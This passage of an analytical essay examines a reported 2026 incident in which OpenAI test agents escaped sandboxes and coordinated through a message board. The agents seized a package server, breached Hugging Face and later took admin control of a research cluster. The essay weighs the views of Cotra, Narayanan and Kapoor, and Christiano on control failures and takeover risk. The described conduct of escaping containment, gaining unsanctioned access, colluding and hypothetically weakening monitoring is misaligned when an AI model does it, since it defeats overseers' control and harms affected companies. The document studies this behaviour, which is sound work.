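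Her figure measures how far behaviour has moved. It is not a probability, nobody has a scale on which to check it, and it does not show whether defenders would win. Cotra addresses that question with a forecast about capability. She expects that within six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and grow as the company handed over more of its work. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

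Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, treat the breach primarily as a security problem and focus on opportunity. They argue that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with known control methods it did not use, that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that companies would probably achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They don't consider a rogue agent catastrophic in itself. They think people should identify specific dangers, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

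They also concede that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that methods that work today will fail against more capable agents unless people keep investing in better methods. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

The breach would not have happened if the agents had stopped when they found that a task was impossible, or if the sandboxes had held, so looking for one true cause will not settle whether alignment or security failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security. It is more useful to ask which remedy will keep working as models improve. In early July OpenAI's security team closed the route that agents had used to gain control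 of the package server, and agents found another way out the day after testing resumed. This gives reason to doubt that a company can rely on fixing vulnerabilities one at a time, although proper isolation and monitoring would have been much harder to get past.

Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This fits their view that AI's dangers will grow gradually and visibly. Cotra replies, in effect, that the agents hardly tried to hide from people and could easily have hidden if that had been their aim. She seems right that the July agents are a poor guide to how visible later ones will be. Still, the public outcry over a fairly small harm supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that society will react before a disaster, provided it finds out.

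### Christiano's reading

Christiano goes further than either side, saying in his November lectures, as Wiblin summarises them, that the breach followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents began with a narrow task, found one another, gained access nobody had given them, and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. The two main escalations missing were seeing humans as obstacles to overcome and wanting to take over completely.

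Both missing steps concern inclination. If Christiano is right, people were relying in July on what the agents happened to want, although the agents would also have needed to be far more capable for a takeover attempt to succeed. The missing steps are less reassuring if a model could easily take them. An agent whose run ends in three days has little time to use any power it gains, which is one reason to expect modest ambitions. But the agents on the board passed their work on to successors, so the group's project lasted longer than many of the runs. An agent that wants a high score also has a reason to treat people as obstacles once they get between it and the score, though in July the agents thought that only software stood in their way.

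Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, and well above that if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He was answering a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a takeover within six to 12 months (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His estimate concerns future systems, not the July agents. In the lectures, he compared the chance of takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and said he hoped they would do better. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

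Christiano's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of takeover in the next year depends heavily on capability. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. If nearly all the risk came from that possibility, the two figures would imply a chance of about 30 per cent that superintelligence, once built, takes over within the year. This calculation is rough, because only the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could agree with everything Christiano says about the breach and still put next year's risk close to zero.

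Opportunity also matters to his advice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and overtake it. He thinks fixing the security would take months at least, and he admits few people share his view.

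### Ten runs out of 122

During cyber testing, the UK's AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. This is a smaller event than the breach but better evidence in one respect, because the total number of runs is known. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues transcripts of agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts were the right choice for explaining an attack, but they cannot show how often agents misbehave in general.

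With only 122 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 14 per cent, even if the runs were independent. The count also doesn't distinguish trivial unsanctioned actions from serious ones. It does suggest that OpenAI's package server was not the whole problem. Wijk and colleagues likewise mention that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards.

An 8 per cent rate of unsanctioned actions matters more when agents can follow one another. In 50 independent runs, the chance that at least one would include such an action is 99 per cent. If the other 49 agents could see what the first had done, they might join in, as most of the agents on OpenAI's board did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the remedy is to keep the 50 agents apart. Someone who blames alignment could reply that OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart.

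### What would change each side's mind

People who attribute the breach to poor alignment should worry less if agents that are given an impossible task and a way to break out of their environment reliably stop and report the problem. OpenAI is now training its models to do this. The behaviour would have to hold in settings that look nothing like ExploitGym, since a model could learn to behave well only in tests it recognises as similar.

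Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their view if agents got past controls that independent experts had approved in advance. An incident that agents had hidden from people for months would also count against their view, because they expect trouble to be gradual and visible. One test they name themselves is whether the reaction to these incidents leads companies to change their behavior.

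Christiano's reading would gain a lot of support from transcripts in which agents worked out how to keep people from interfering, and lose some if agents accepted a human decision to stop them when they had the means to carry on. Some agents waited after Hugging Face revoked their access at the end of the attack. But one of them guessed that the service was overloaded, so its waiting isn't evidence of whether it would defer to a person.

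Some evidence that could change assessments of capability, intent and opportunity already exists. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, where the people who could stop them were OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI has described the intrusion, but it set the independent investigation to end on 13 July, so Wijk and colleagues did not examine those agents' reasoning.
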